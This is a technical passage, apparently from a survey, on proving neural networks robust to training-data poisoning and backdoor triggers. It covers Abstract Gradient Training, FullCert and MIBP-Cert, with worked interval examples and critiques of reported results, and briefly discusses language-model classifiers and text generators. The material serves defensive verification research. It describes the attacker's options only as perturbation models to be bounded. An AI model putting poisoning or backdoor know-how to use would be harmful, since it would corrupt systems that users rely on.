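The staged versions start with a semidefinite relaxation that omits some constraints and add them back if the proof fails. For one image of an 8, the looser relaxation gave an upper bound of 0.036 on the score of class 2 minus the score of the correct class. Because that bound is positive, it doesn't rule out misclassification as a 2. The full relaxation gave −0.179, which proves that no allowed change to the image makes class 2 score higher than the correct class.

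But adding stages does not always save time. On network A, without the LP method, the loosest semidefinite version certified 42% of the images in an average of 104 minutes, an intermediate version certified 88% in 152 minutes, and the full version also certified 88% but took 329 minutes. Running them in order took 231 minutes on average, and skipping unhelpful stages reduced this to 192. The intermediate version alone would have been faster than either and certified just as many images.

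## Bounding everything a training run could produce

Interval bound propagation and CROWN start from known weights. If an attacker can alter the training data, the final weights are uncertain too. A practical method therefore computes a region that is certain to contain every set of weights training could produce, then bounds the harm over that region.

### Replacing datasets with weights

Let $\Theta$ be a set of weights that contains the result of training on every allowed dataset, so that $M(\tilde D)\in\Theta$ for every $\tilde D\in\mathcal{T}(D)$. Such a set provides parameter bounds. For any measure of harm $J$,

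$$J^\ast=\max_{\tilde D\in\mathcal{T}(D)}J\big(M(\tilde D)\big)\;\le\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta}J(\theta).$$

To prove the bound, let $\theta^\circ$ be the weights that result from the most harmful allowed dataset. Since $\theta^\circ$ lies in $\Theta$, the maximum over $\Theta$ is at least $J(\theta^\circ)=J^\ast$.

The right-hand side is the most harm a network can do if its weights lie in a known region. It doesn't involve datasets or training, and bound propagation can compute an upper bound $U$ on it. Since the right-hand side is at least $J^\ast$, so is $U$. The same region works for every test input and every measure of harm, so one pass through training is enough for any number of certificates.

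As with any relaxation, the bound may be too high, because $\Theta$ may also contain weights that no allowed dataset produces. A useful region has to be small and have a shape that is easy to compute with.

The exact set of reachable weights is rarely easy to describe. For linear models, *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) shows how to update an exact description of a set of weights after a step of gradient descent, but the description grows exponentially with the number of steps. The simplest alternative is a box, which records a lower and upper limit for each weight and ignores all relations between weights.

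### Abstract Gradient Training

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), a way to compute such boxes. A longer 2025 paper by Sosnin and colleagues, named after the method, extended it to other shapes, including versions that use an optimisation solver. The interval version runs alongside ordinary training and updates the box after every batch.

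Like the exact method for whole training runs, AGT fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. It also assumes that the attacker cannot influence settings such as the step size and the number of steps. These assumptions can be relaxed, but this loosens the bounds. For example, to allow any order of the examples, one could take the most extreme gradients from the whole dataset at every step instead of from the current batch.

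The initial weights are known, so the box starts with zero width. For each batch, AGT then bounds the network's outputs, each example's gradient and the average gradient, and uses the bounds on the average gradient to update the box.

In the forward pass, AGT has to multiply uncertain weights by uncertain activations. Suppose a weight lies between 1 and 2 and an activation between −1 and 3. The smallest and largest products occur at the ends of the intervals, so it is enough to compute the four endpoint products, −1, 3, −2 and 6, which give a range from −2 to 6. For whole layers, a faster rule due to Rump describes each interval by its midpoint and radius and needs only ordinary matrix multiplications. In this example it gives a range from −3 to 6, which is wider but still valid.

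AGT can also use a form of CROWN here. CROWN normally uses the sign of a coefficient to choose between an upper and a lower line, but if the weights are uncertain, the sign may be too. When the sign is uncertain, AGT replaces the lines with constant limits. This form of CROWN tends to be tighter for deep networks, but plain intervals can be tighter for shallow ones, so the 2024 experiments compute both and keep the tighter limits.

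AGT next bounds the gradient of each example by working backwards from the loss through the layers, again with intervals. If a ReLU unit could be either active or inactive, AGT multiplies the derivative by the interval from 0 to 1.

A model with a single weight $w$, output $wx$ and loss $(wx-y)^2$ has gradient $2(wx-y)x$. If earlier poisoning could have put $w$ anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, and the next example has $x=2$ and $y=1$, the output lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and the gradient between 3.2 and 4.8. If the attacker can also move this label by up to 0.5, the gradient can be anywhere from 1.2 to 6.8. AGT needs both intervals because earlier poisoning affects every example's gradient, but the attacker can alter only some of the examples in a batch.

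The choice of loss also affects how tight the guarantees are. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient depends on the probabilities the network assigns to the classes. If every class score lies between −1 and 1, the interval limits allow each of two classes a probability of up to 0.88, and each of ten classes up to 0.45. These upper limits add up to 1.76 for two classes and 4.5 for ten, although real probabilities add up to 1. AGT gives weaker guarantees for tasks with many classes than for two-class tasks or for regression, in which the network predicts a number.

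**The update.** Suppose AGT has found that the average gradient for some weight lies between $G^L$ and $G^U$. If the old limits on the weight are $\theta^L$ and $\theta^U$, the new ones are

$$\theta^L-\alpha\,G^U\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta^U-\alpha\,G^L.$$

If the old box contains all the weights that training could have reached so far, the new box contains all the weights it could reach after one more step. The initial box contains the initial weights, so by induction the final box contains every possible result. The intervals can only get wider from step to step.

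### Combining the gradients of a batch

AGT bounds the average gradient with a separate rule for each of the three perturbation models. Assuming that the attacker has altered every example in the batch would be simplest, but it would ignore the budget $n$.

For a single weight, let $g_i^U$ be the upper limit on the gradient of example $i$ if the attacker leaves it alone, and $\tilde g_i^U$ the upper limit if the attacker may alter it. In the one-weight model above, these are 4.8 and 6.8. The batch has $|B|$ examples.

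| What the attacker can do to up to $n$ examples | Upper limit on the average gradient |
|---|---|
| Remove them | Add the $\lvert B\rvert-n$ largest values of $g_i^U$ and divide by $\lvert B\rvert-n$ |
| Alter them within fixed limits | Add all the $g_i^U$ and the $n$ largest values of $\tilde g_i^U-g_i^U$, then divide by $\lvert B\rvert$ |
| Replace them with arbitrary new ones | Add the $\lvert B\rvert-n$ largest values of $g_i^U$ and $n\kappa$, then divide by $\lvert B\rvert$ |

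The lower limits follow the same rules with smallest in place of largest and $-n\kappa$ in place of $n\kappa$.

The number $\kappa$ is necessary because a new example can have an arbitrarily large gradient. In the one-weight model, a new example with $x=2$ and a label of minus one million has a gradient of about four million. One such example could move the weight almost anywhere, so no finite interval would contain all the possible results. Gradient clipping prevents this by changing every gradient entry above $\kappa$ to $\kappa$ and every entry below $-\kappa$ to $-\kappa$ before averaging. A new example can then add at most $\kappa$ to the sum.

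A certificate against arbitrary replacement applies only to a network whose actual training run used clipping. For removals and limited alterations, AGT can analyse training without clipping. Training methods that protect privacy also clip gradients, but they usually limit the length of an example's whole gradient vector. AGT clips each entry of the vector separately because this works better with intervals.

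All three rules apply the budget to each batch separately. If training uses 200 batches and $n=10$, the limits cover attackers who alter ten examples in every batch, or 2,000 in total. They also cover an attacker who can alter only ten examples in the whole dataset, but are looser than necessary for that case. If the attacker doesn't know the order of the examples and the poisoned ones spread evenly over the batches, we can use statistics to bound how many fall in any one batch, but the guarantee then holds only with a stated probability.

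### A batch of four

This example uses a batch of four points, a budget of $n=1$ and a model with two weights, both equal to 1. This is the first step, so the weights are known and each gradient is a single number. The last two columns show how far the attacker could move each point's gradients, up or down, by altering that point.

| Point | Gradient for weight 1 | Possible change for weight 1 | Possible change for weight 2 |
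|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The gradients for weight 1 add up to 0.6, so without an attack their average is 0.15. With $\kappa=1$, the rules give these limits:

| Attack on one point | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.067 | 0.8 / 3 ≈ 0.267 |
| Alter it | (0.6 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.025 | (0.6 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.275 |
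| Replace it | (0.2 − 1) / 4 = −0.2 | (0.8 + 1) / 4 = 0.45 |

Removing point 3, which has the smallest gradient, gives the highest average, and removing point 1 gives the lowest. If the attacker can alter a point and the step size is 0.4, the new limits on weight 1 are 1 − 0.4 × 0.275 = 0.89 and 1 − 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.99.

Altering point 1 can add 0.5 to the gradient sum for weight 1, and altering point 3 can add 0.6 to the sum for weight 2. AGT bounds each weight separately, using the worst point for each, so its box includes both increases at once. No single altered point can cause both, because point 1 can add only 0.1 to the sum for weight 2, and point 3 can add only 0.1 to the sum for weight 1.

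Suppose the harm is the amount by which an attack lowers the sum of the two weights. An increase of 1 in a gradient sum lowers the corresponding weight by 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. Altering one point can add at most 0.7 to the two gradient sums combined, which happens with point 3, so the harm is at most 0.07. The box allows 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, which gives a bound of 0.11. If the user can accept a harm of 0.1, the network is safe but AGT fails to certify it. This happens even if the attacker can reach the end of each interval, so that each weight's interval is exact on its own.

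In a real network the same thing happens across thousands of weights. Sosnin and colleagues note that the worst $n$ examples are unlikely to be the same for every weight, and that this can make the limits loose. In return, AGT only has to sort a list of numbers for each weight instead of searching through combinations of examples.

The size of this effect depends on what the attacker can change. On 3,000 points from the Halfmoons dataset, Sosnin and colleagues found the tightest bounds for removal and the loosest for arbitrary replacement. In the 2024 paper, they found that flipping five labels per batch widened the bounds of a small classifier about as much as limited changes to the features of 200 examples. A flipped label moves all the way from one class to the other, whereas each feature could move only a short distance. In regression, changing features widens the bounds more than changing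 labels if both can move by the same amount, because a changed feature affects both the forward and backward passes, while a changed label affects only the backward pass.

### Testing the finished network

After the last update, AGT runs a forward pass on each test input to bound every class's score over all weights in the final box. If the predicted class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound, no allowed dataset can change the prediction. Sosnin and colleagues call such a prediction certified stable. If it is also right, it is certified correct and counts towards certified accuracy.

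For regression, the network's output lies in an interval, and the end furthest from the true value gives an upper bound on the squared error. For a backdoor attack, the bound must also cover changes to the test input, since the attacker can add a trigger to it. The user can define a set of acceptable answers for each input. Sosnin and colleagues give the example of a system that may safely mistake a lane marking for a person but must never mistake a person for a lane marking.

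### How long it takes

Interval calculations cost at most about four times as much as ordinary ones. Both papers say that AGT typically adds less than a factor of two to the training time, but the running times in the 2024 paper are more mixed:

| Experiment | Ordinary training, seconds per step | AGT, seconds per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household power | 0.12 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| MNIST digits | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
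| Retinal scans | 0.10 | 0.96 | 9.6 |
| Steering | 42 | 53 | 1.3 |

Only two of the four ratios are below 2. The highest is for the retinal scans, where AGT took almost ten times as long as ordinary training. With the form of CROWN for uncertain weights, the work per example grows as $k^2w^3$ for a network with $k$ layers of $w$ units each, compared with $kw^2$ for ordinary training or plain intervals.

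### Household power, retinal scans and steering

The largest dataset in the 2024 paper contains about two million measurements of household electricity use, with 11 features each. The main network has one hidden layer of 50 units and about 650 weights and biases in total. Training makes one pass through the data in batches of 10,000, which takes about 205 updates. After each update, AGT computes lower and upper bounds for the mean squared error on test data.

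The bounds loosened as the attacker could change more examples or change each of them further. But they were still informative with $n=10{,}000$, when the attacker could make small changes to every example in the dataset. With the attack fixed at 100 examples per batch, the bounds were looser for wider and deeper networks. Larger batches tightened the bounds, because the 100 poisoned examples made up a smaller share of each average. A larger step size sped up learning but also made the bounds loosen faster.

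The second case study uses OCTMNIST, a collection of 97,477 retinal scans with one normal and three abnormal classes. The task is to tell normal scans from abnormal ones. The researchers first trained a small convolutional network without the rarest abnormal class, Drusen, using a method that makes the network less sensitive to small changes in the pixels. They then retrained only the last dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them Drusen, and supposed that an attacker might have tampered with the Drusen scans.

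If the certified accuracy is higher than the accuracy before this second stage of training, called fine-tuning, then fine-tuning is sure to help even under the worst possible attack. When the attacker could change only labels, the certified accuracy stayed above the accuracy before fine-tuning up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, or 20% of the Drusen scans. When the attacker could change only pixels, it fell below that accuracy for changes larger than 0.02 per pixel on about 500 scans.

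Both papers state that increasing $\kappa$ can improve certified accuracy in this experiment while lowering ordinary accuracy. "Increasing" should probably be "decreasing", since a smaller $\kappa$ clips more strongly and a larger one widens the limits in the replacement rule.

The results for backdoors were much weaker. Even without poisoning, allowing the attacker to change each pixel of the test image by 0.009 brought certified accuracy below 50%. The 2024 paper concludes that the network is highly susceptible to such changes. But loose bounds may also explain the low certified accuracy, and the paper notes that a tighter method at test time could give stronger guarantees.

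The third study uses PilotNet, a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. The researchers trained it on five videos from a public self-driving dataset, then fine-tuned its dense layers on a sixth video with difficult lighting, assuming an attacker could shift some of the recorded steering angles. Fine-tuning reduced the error on the new video. The certified error rose with the number of altered angles, and the rate depended strongly on how far each angle could shift. For one case, with up to 300 altered angles per batch and a shift of at most 0.01 each, the researchers drew the certified range of steering directions on the camera images.

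These experiments use large batches and few passes through the data, which AGT often needs to give informative guarantees. The two fine-tuning studies also don't update most of the network. The convolutional layers keep their weights from the earlier training, so a certificate doesn't cover poisoning at that stage.

Sosnin and colleagues also compared the bounds with real attacks. On the power data, one attack changed the features of 2,000 examples per batch to push two chosen weights in a given direction. The poisoned runs stayed close to the clean one, well inside the boxes. Another attack replaced examples with randomly labelled copies of a target point, to keep the network from learning the point's true label. The error on the target did not reach the certified limits. Randomly mislabelling Drusen scans reduced accuracy considerably, but not below the certified value. These attacks were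 simple, so stronger ones might come closer to the bounds.

### FullCert

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, developed a similar method around the same time. It treats training and the prediction that follows as a single calculation, whose inputs are the whole training set and one test input. The attacker can change both. A certificate proves that

$$f(x',\theta)=y\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta\text{ and every allowed test input }x',$$

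where $y$ is the correct class.

FullCert also starts with known weights and carries intervals through the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. Its perturbation model doesn't limit how many examples can be altered. Every feature of every training example can move by up to $\epsilon$, so FullCert doesn't need to choose the worst $n$ examples. The AGT rule for altered examples gives the same result if $n$ equals the batch size, because the sum then contains $\tilde g_i^U$ for every example.

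Certifying against such a powerful attacker is difficult, so the experiments allow only tiny changes. On Two-Moons, a dataset like Halfmoons, the network reached a certified accuracy of 75% when trained from scratch with $\epsilon=0.001$. On MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, certified accuracy was 60% with $\epsilon=0.0001$. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, which is too small to save in such a file. The MNIST result shows that a joint guarantee is possible, but not yet against a realistic attack.

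Lorenz and colleagues got better results by first training the network on 100 examples that the attacker could not change. Networks that were more accurate after this stage ended with higher certified accuracy. A network that is already close to its final weights needs fewer uncertain steps, much as in the fine-tuning experiments with AGT. However, this approach also assumes that some of the data is trustworthy.

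### Data removal and private prediction

If people withdraw their data, bounds for up to $n$ removals show which predictions would stay the same after retraining without it. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that a model could remain in use while deletion requests are pending, as long as every prediction it makes is certified this way. Private prediction adds random noise to a model's answers to hide the influence of any one person's data. The standard method adds enough noise to cover the possibility that one person could flip any answer. AGT can prove that many answers would stay the same even if several examples were replaced, so those answers need less noise. In three experiments, this kept accuracy close to the noise-free level under privacy requirements up to ten times as strict as the standard method could handle.

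### The largest models so far

One of the privacy experiments used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to turn each of 40,000 film reviews into a list of 768 numbers. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units was then trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. AGT bounded the roughly 77,000 parameters of this small network, while those of GPT-2 stayed fixed.

By late 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker had applied the same approach to more recent language models in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026). They trained classifiers to recognise hate speech from the outputs of Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, which nominally have 1 to 2 billion parameters. They also trained classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, on features from the image network ResNet-18. These appear to be the largest models in any published work with deterministic parameter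 bounds. Again, only the added classifier's weights vary, so the bounds do not cover poisoning of the data used to train the language models.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker aim to bound the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average loss on new data and on its training data. A model whose predictions hardly depend on any single training example has a small expected gap. They use AGT to bound how much the loss could change if someone replaced some of the examples, then use statistics to turn this into a bound on the expected gap. The parameter bounds are certain, but the final result holds only with a chosen probability because the training set is a random sample.

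The method also requires a bound that stays finite even if someone replaces the entire training set. Clipping provides one by keeping every gradient entry between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. The average gradient then stays in the same range, so with step size $\alpha$, no weight can move by more than $\alpha\kappa$ in a step. If $\alpha=0.1$ and $\kappa=0.05$, each weight stays within 0.5 of its initial value for 100 steps, whatever the data. In the language-model experiments, smaller $\kappa$ gave tighter bounds. On ImageNet, the bounds became looser as the classifier got deeper.

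Classifying text is also much simpler than generating it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) argues that a guarantee against any change in the output is the wrong goal for text generators, and that security-critical uses need proof that an attacker cannot cause particular harmful outputs. Its example is a model that proposes to transfer money to a client. The paper contrasts its approach with methods that combine many separately trained models, not with parameter bounds. It also considers fine-tuning only part of the model, which reduces computation but weakens the guarantees.

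## Why a true property fails to be certified, and how to tighten the bound

When a method fails to certify a property, running an attack is usually the quickest way to find out whether the property is false or the bound is too loose.

### Attack first, then look for the looseness

Suppose that a user accepts an error rate of up to $b=10\%$ and a certifier returns $U=13\%$. If an attack gives a lower bound $L$ above 10%, the property is false. If the best attack reaches only 8%, the question stays open, but the three numbers show how much a better bound would have to achieve. It would have to be at least 3 points lower than $U$, and it can't be more than 5 points lower, because no valid upper bound is below $L$. A better method therefore has to close at least the share

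$$\frac{U-b}{U-L}$$

of the gap between the bounds, which is 60% here. If a stronger attack raises $L$ to 9.5%, the share rises to 86%, and only a nearly exact method could succeed. If $U$ had been 10.5% and $L$ 8%, closing 20% of the gap might have been enough.

A good attack also helps with the proof, because the exact method of Sosnin and colleagues can use it as a starting solution.

If the attack fails, the next step is to find out where the bound loses precision. With parameter bounds there are two stages to check, the box $\Theta$ of reachable weights and the bound on the harm over that box:

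$$J^\ast\;\le\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta}J(\theta)\;\le\;U.$$

Either inequality may account for most of the gap. To find out which, the user can search inside the box, without retraining, for weights that cause more harm than $b$. If the search finds any, the middle term is above $b$, so improving the second stage cannot produce a certificate and the box has to shrink. If it finds none, a tighter method for the second stage is worth trying first.

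It also helps to rerun the calculation with no poisoning allowed. The box then shrinks to the single point that clean training reaches, so any remaining failure comes from the second stage or the network itself. In the retinal-scan experiment with backdoors, certified accuracy was below 50% even without poisoning, so tighter parameter bounds alone could not have raised it above 50% for the same change to the test images.

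### One weight, counted twice

The main weakness of interval methods is already visible in a model with one weight. Let the output be $\theta$, whatever the input, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$. The gradient is $\theta-y$, so each training step computes

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha(\theta-y).$$

The correct label is 1, and at every step the attacker can choose any $y$ within $\nu$ of 1. The initial weight is known.

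To find the true range of $\theta$, collect the terms: $\theta'=(1-\alpha)\theta+\alpha y$. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, both coefficients are positive, so the largest $\theta'$ comes from the largest $\theta$ and the largest $y$. If $w_t$ is the width of the range after $t$ steps, then

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,w_t+2\alpha\nu,\qquad w_0=0.$$

The difference between $2\nu$ and $w_t$ shrinks by the factor $1-\alpha$ at each step, which gives

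$$w_t=2\nu\big(1-(1-\alpha)^t\big).$$

The width levels off at $2\nu$. However long training lasts, the attacker can only shift the weight about as far as the labels.

Interval arithmetic works on the update as originally written. It first bounds the gradient $\theta-y$, whose interval has width $w_t+2\nu$. It then subtracts $\alpha$ times this interval from the interval for $\theta$. Subtracting intervals adds their widths, so

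$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\alpha(w_t+2\nu)=(1+\alpha)\,w_t+2\alpha\nu.$$

Adding $2\nu$ to both sides shows that $w_t+2\nu$ grows by the factor $1+\alpha$ at each step. Hence

$$w_t=2\nu\big((1+\alpha)^t-1\big).$$

With $\alpha=\nu=0.1$, the two widths are:

| Steps | True width | Interval width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 23.3 |

The difference arises because $\theta$ appears twice in the update. To reach the upper end of the new interval, $\theta$ would have to be at the top of its range in the first occurrence and at the bottom in the second. This cannot happen in any training run, because both occurrences are the same number.

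Suppose training starts at $\theta=1$ and the user requires the final weight to stay within 0.5 of 1. An attacker who sets every label to 1.1 moves the weight by less than 0.1 in 50 steps, and the formula for the true width shows that no attack moves it further. Interval arithmetic confirms the property for up to 18 steps but not for 19 or more. After 50 steps, its upper bound on the shift is 11.6.

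Certification fails here because the method's interval keeps growing even after the attacker stops. If only the first label is poisoned, later training on correct labels almost erases the damage, and the true width after 50 steps is about 0.0001. But the interval is 2.1 wide, because each later step multiplies its width by 1.1.

In this example, collecting the terms before applying interval arithmetic makes the result exact. In a neural network, the gradient depends on the weights through several layers and a loss function, so we cannot simply collect the terms by hand. An optimisation solver can do the equivalent by treating every occurrence of a weight as the same variable when it searches for the largest and smallest updated value.

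Lorenz and colleagues found the same growth when they analysed their interval method FullCert, and showed why training can diverge once the box contains the best weights. Gradient descent approaches the optimum $\theta^\ast$ because, for a convex loss, $(\theta-\theta^\ast)$ times the gradient is positive. In the one-weight model with a correct label, that product is $(\theta-1)^2$. If $\theta$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, interval arithmetic multiplies the range from −0.1 to 0.1 by itself as if the two factors varied independently, and gets −0.01 to 0.01. The negative values correspond to steps away from the optimum, which never actually occur.

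### Other sources of looseness

**Multi-class losses.** As described earlier, interval limits on the class probabilities in the cross-entropy loss ignore that the probabilities add up to 1. Another source of looseness is the formula for the probability of class $c$,

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}},$$

where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$. The score $z_c$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. With two classes and scores between −1 and 1, using the highest value of $z_c$ above the line and the lowest below gives an upper limit of 3.69 on a probability. Lorenz and colleagues use the same value of $z_c$ in both places, which lowers the limit to 0.88, the true maximum. For two-class tasks, the hinge loss with its exact encoding avoids the problem.

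**The shape of the region.** A box allows every combination of its limits, including combinations that no poisoned dataset produces, as in the batch of four examples earlier. Suppose that training can end only at the weights (1, 0) or (0, 1). The tightest box also contains (1, 1), where the weights sum to 2, although the true sum is always 1. Adding the constraint $\theta_1+\theta_2\le 1$ excludes (1, 1). Sosnin and colleagues describe such regions in *Abstract Gradient Training* as polytopes, sets with flat faces that limit chosen combinations of weights. Each face requires solving another optimisation problem, so the combinations are best chosen for their relevance to the property. In a linear model, the score of a test point is a linear combination of the weights, so a face that limits that combination bounds the score directly.

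**Fresh budgets.** Applying the attacker's budget to each batch separately loosens the bound even more when training makes several passes. Suppose the attacker can flip one label, and training makes seven passes with two batches each. The same flipped label is then used in seven of the 14 updates, but the separate calculations allow a different flipped label in each of the 14. This made no difference in the one-weight model, because the worst label is the same at every step, but it usually does.

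Sosnin and colleagues (2024) note that interval and CROWN bounds tend to weaken exponentially with network depth. When the weights are uncertain, plain intervals can be tighter than CROWN because the order of the multiplications matters. Suppose a weight in [1, 2] multiplies the difference of two inputs that both equal 1. Interval arithmetic works forwards, computing the difference first, and gets exactly 0. CROWN works backwards and multiplies out the brackets, so it subtracts one interval [1, 2] from another and gets [−1, 1].

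An inaccurate description of the allowed changes can loosen a bound before training starts. Many programs store a survey answer with five options as five numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. If the answer is missing, a box lets each number vary independently between 0 and 1, so it also allows all five answers at once or none. Requiring the numbers to be whole and add up to 1 leaves only the five real possibilities.

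### Ten weights and one flipped label

Sosnin and colleagues compared how tight a bound different calculations give, using a problem small enough to solve by brute force. Their dataset has 128 points in two interlocking half-moons, and the attacker can flip one label. The model is linear, with ten weights acting on powers and products of the two coordinates. Training uses the hinge loss and makes seven passes over the data in batches of 64, for 14 updates in total.

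Interval propagation took 2.2 seconds and gave ten intervals with a total width of 339.7. The four alternatives solve two optimisation problems for each weight, one for its smallest value and one for its largest. The exact program keeps the products of unknowns and the yes-or-no choices, such as which label to flip and whether each hinge loss is active. A second version relaxes only the products, replacing each with linear limits based on the ranges of its factors. A third relaxes only the choices, so the attacker can partially flip several labels as long as the parts add up to one. The linear program relaxes both.

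The program can solve for all 14 updates together, or it can solve for a shorter window of updates, save the resulting box and start the next window from it. The table gives the total width, with the running time in seconds in brackets.

| Updates per window | Linear program | Relaxed choices only | Relaxed products only | Exact program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311.3 (66) | 296.4 (4,418) | 207.5 (355) | 198.5 (290) |
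| 3 | 275.4 (60) | 244.8 (28,954) | 78.2 (37,849) | 79.0 (54,192) |
| 5 | 243.7 (86) | 233.5 (30,689) | 55.8 (58,724) | 52.2 (54,634) |
| 7 | 228.5 (105) | 220.7 (25,170) | 65.5 (66,705) | 65.1 (67,847) |
| 14 (whole run) | 207.7 (157) | 201.9 (33,157) | 16.6 (9,020) | 15.3 (3,240) |

Over the whole run, the exact program reduced the total width from 339.7 to 15.3, so more than 95% of the interval width was looseness. The linear program removed about 40% of this excess in under three minutes. Most of the remaining excess came from relaxing the choices. Relaxing only the choices gave a width of 201.9, while relaxing only the products gave 16.6, close to the exact result. However, the model is linear and the attacker cannot change the features, so no unknown weight multiplies an unknown activation. In a network with hidden layers, relaxing the products may loosen the bound much more.

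The column for the exact program also shows how much precision each saved box loses. With one update per window, every step is exact, but the total width is still 198.5, 13 times the width for the whole run. A saved box leaves out the relations between the weights. It also leaves out which label the attacker has flipped, so the attacker's budget resets in each new window.

### Why longer windows sometimes gave wider bounds

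Going from five to seven updates per window widened the exact program's bounds from 52.2 to 65.1. Sosnin and colleagues do not explain this result, but the likely cause is their one-hour limit on each optimisation problem. If the solver stops early, it returns a looser bound, which becomes part of the starting box for the next window and makes the next problems harder too.

The table contains strong evidence that the solver stopped early. With three updates per window, the exact program's width is 79.0, larger than the 78.2 from the version with relaxed products. A relaxation can't give tighter limits than the exact program if the solver finishes every problem. The running times also fit this explanation. With seven updates per window, there are two windows and 40 problems, and the exact program took an average of 28 minutes per problem. The linear program finished quickly throughout, and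 its bounds narrowed each time the window length increased.

Time limits may be only part of the explanation. Windows of five save a box after updates 5 and 10, while windows of seven save one after update 7. Because update 7 is not one of the earlier cut points, the longer windows are not guaranteed to be tighter, even with unlimited time. That is guaranteed only if they remove some cuts and leave the others in place. A window covering the whole run removes every cut, so if the solver finishes, its result is at least as tight as any other in the column.

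Surprisingly, the exact program for the whole run was also much faster than the one for windows of three, five or seven updates. All 20 of its problems together took 3,240 seconds, less than the time limit for a single problem, so none can have timed out. This is probably because the whole run starts from known weights, so the only unknown is which label the attacker flips, if any. That leaves 129 possible training runs. A later window starts from a box in which ten weights can vary continuously, so the solver has to divide those ranges as well.

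Sosnin and colleagues retrained on all 128 flipped datasets and compared the results with the exact limits. For every weight, at least one flip reached the lower limit and at least one reached the upper limit, so no smaller box could contain all the results. The area in which the box could not certify predictions was still slightly larger than the area in which a flip could change them. The limits of different weights come from different flips, so the box includes combinations of weights that no flip produces. A box with ten weights has 1,024 corners, but training can reach at most 129 points. This gap comes from the box shape, so a solver that only computes limits on individual weights cannot remove it, however long it runs. The later exact method avoids the box by maximising the harm directly.

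### MIBP-Cert: exact steps with boxes between them

For larger attacks or longer training, solving the whole run exactly is often too slow. MIBP-Cert (Lorenz et al., NeurIPS 2025) uses windows of one step. For each update, it writes the allowed data changes, the forward and backward passes and the update itself as one mixed-integer program. It then finds the smallest and largest new value of each weight and carries the resulting box to the next step. Because the update is part of the program, both occurrences of a weight must take the same value, and an interval can shrink. In the one-weight model, MIBP-Cert would give the exact width of 0.2 after 50 steps.

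Lorenz and colleagues compared certified accuracy on Two-Moons when the attacker can change every feature of every training point by up to $\epsilon$:

| $\epsilon$ | Sosnin and colleagues | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |

For the two smaller changes, the boxes stay so narrow that extra precision brings no gain, and MIBP-Cert scores slightly lower. Its bounds would be at least as tight as interval bounds on the same training run, so the small deficits must come from differences in training. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the interval boxes grow wider, and MIBP-Cert certifies about 10 points more than FullCert and 12 more than the method of Sosnin and colleagues.

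The comparison with FullCert is not well controlled, because Lorenz and colleagues took FullCert's figures from the earlier paper. The FullCert models were trained on 1,000 points for up to 100 passes, while the MIBP-Cert models were trained on 100 points, typically for 5 to 10 passes. Shorter training alone can tighten bounds. Lorenz and colleagues trained new models with the method of Sosnin and colleagues in a matching setup, so the 12-point difference from that method is better evidence.

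They also conclude from the small standard deviations, such as 0.06 for MIBP-Cert against 11.2 for FullCert at $\epsilon=0.01$, that their training is much more stable. But the two figures seem to be in different units. With 200 test points, each run's accuracy is a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, so runs that average 81.4% must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.2 points. The 0.06 is therefore probably a fraction, meaning 6 points, which would make FullCert's standard deviation about twice as large rather than about 200 times as large.

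The gains vary on other small datasets. For breast cancer diagnosis from 30 features, MIBP-Cert certified 94% of test cases at $\epsilon=0.001$ and 51% at $\epsilon=0.01$, while FullCert certified 83% and 38%. On the three-class Iris dataset, MIBP-Cert raised certified accuracy from 68% to 72% at $\epsilon=0.01$, a difference of one flower in a test set of 25.

MIBP-Cert can also describe the attacker's options more precisely. Lorenz and colleagues used a survey of 714 adults over 50 to predict how often people see a doctor. When missing answers about mental health could take any valid value, 98.6% of test predictions were certain to stay the same. When people might have rated their mental health one level too high, the figure was 91.5%. Some of the other 8.5% may be stable too, because MIBP-Cert is incomplete, so the paper's conclusion that such over-reporting can change those predictions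 does not follow.

### Does solving each step exactly prevent divergence?

Lorenz and colleagues argue that MIBP-Cert avoids both problems they had found in interval training. First, an exact update allows the widths to shrink. Second, if the loss is convex and the step size suitable, $(\theta-\theta^\ast)$ times the gradient has the right sign for each possible pair of current and optimal weights, taken separately. Every possible training run then approaches its optimum.

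Networks with hidden layers do not generally have convex losses, so for them the argument is only a guide. Even when the loss is convex, the argument has a gap, since each run may approach its optimum while the box around all the runs keeps growing because MIBP-Cert saves a new box after every step.

Linear regression with three standardised features gives an example. Suppose that each pair of features has a correlation of 0.6, and let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be the distances of the weights from their best values. With half the squared error as the loss and the whole dataset in one batch, a step of gradient descent gives

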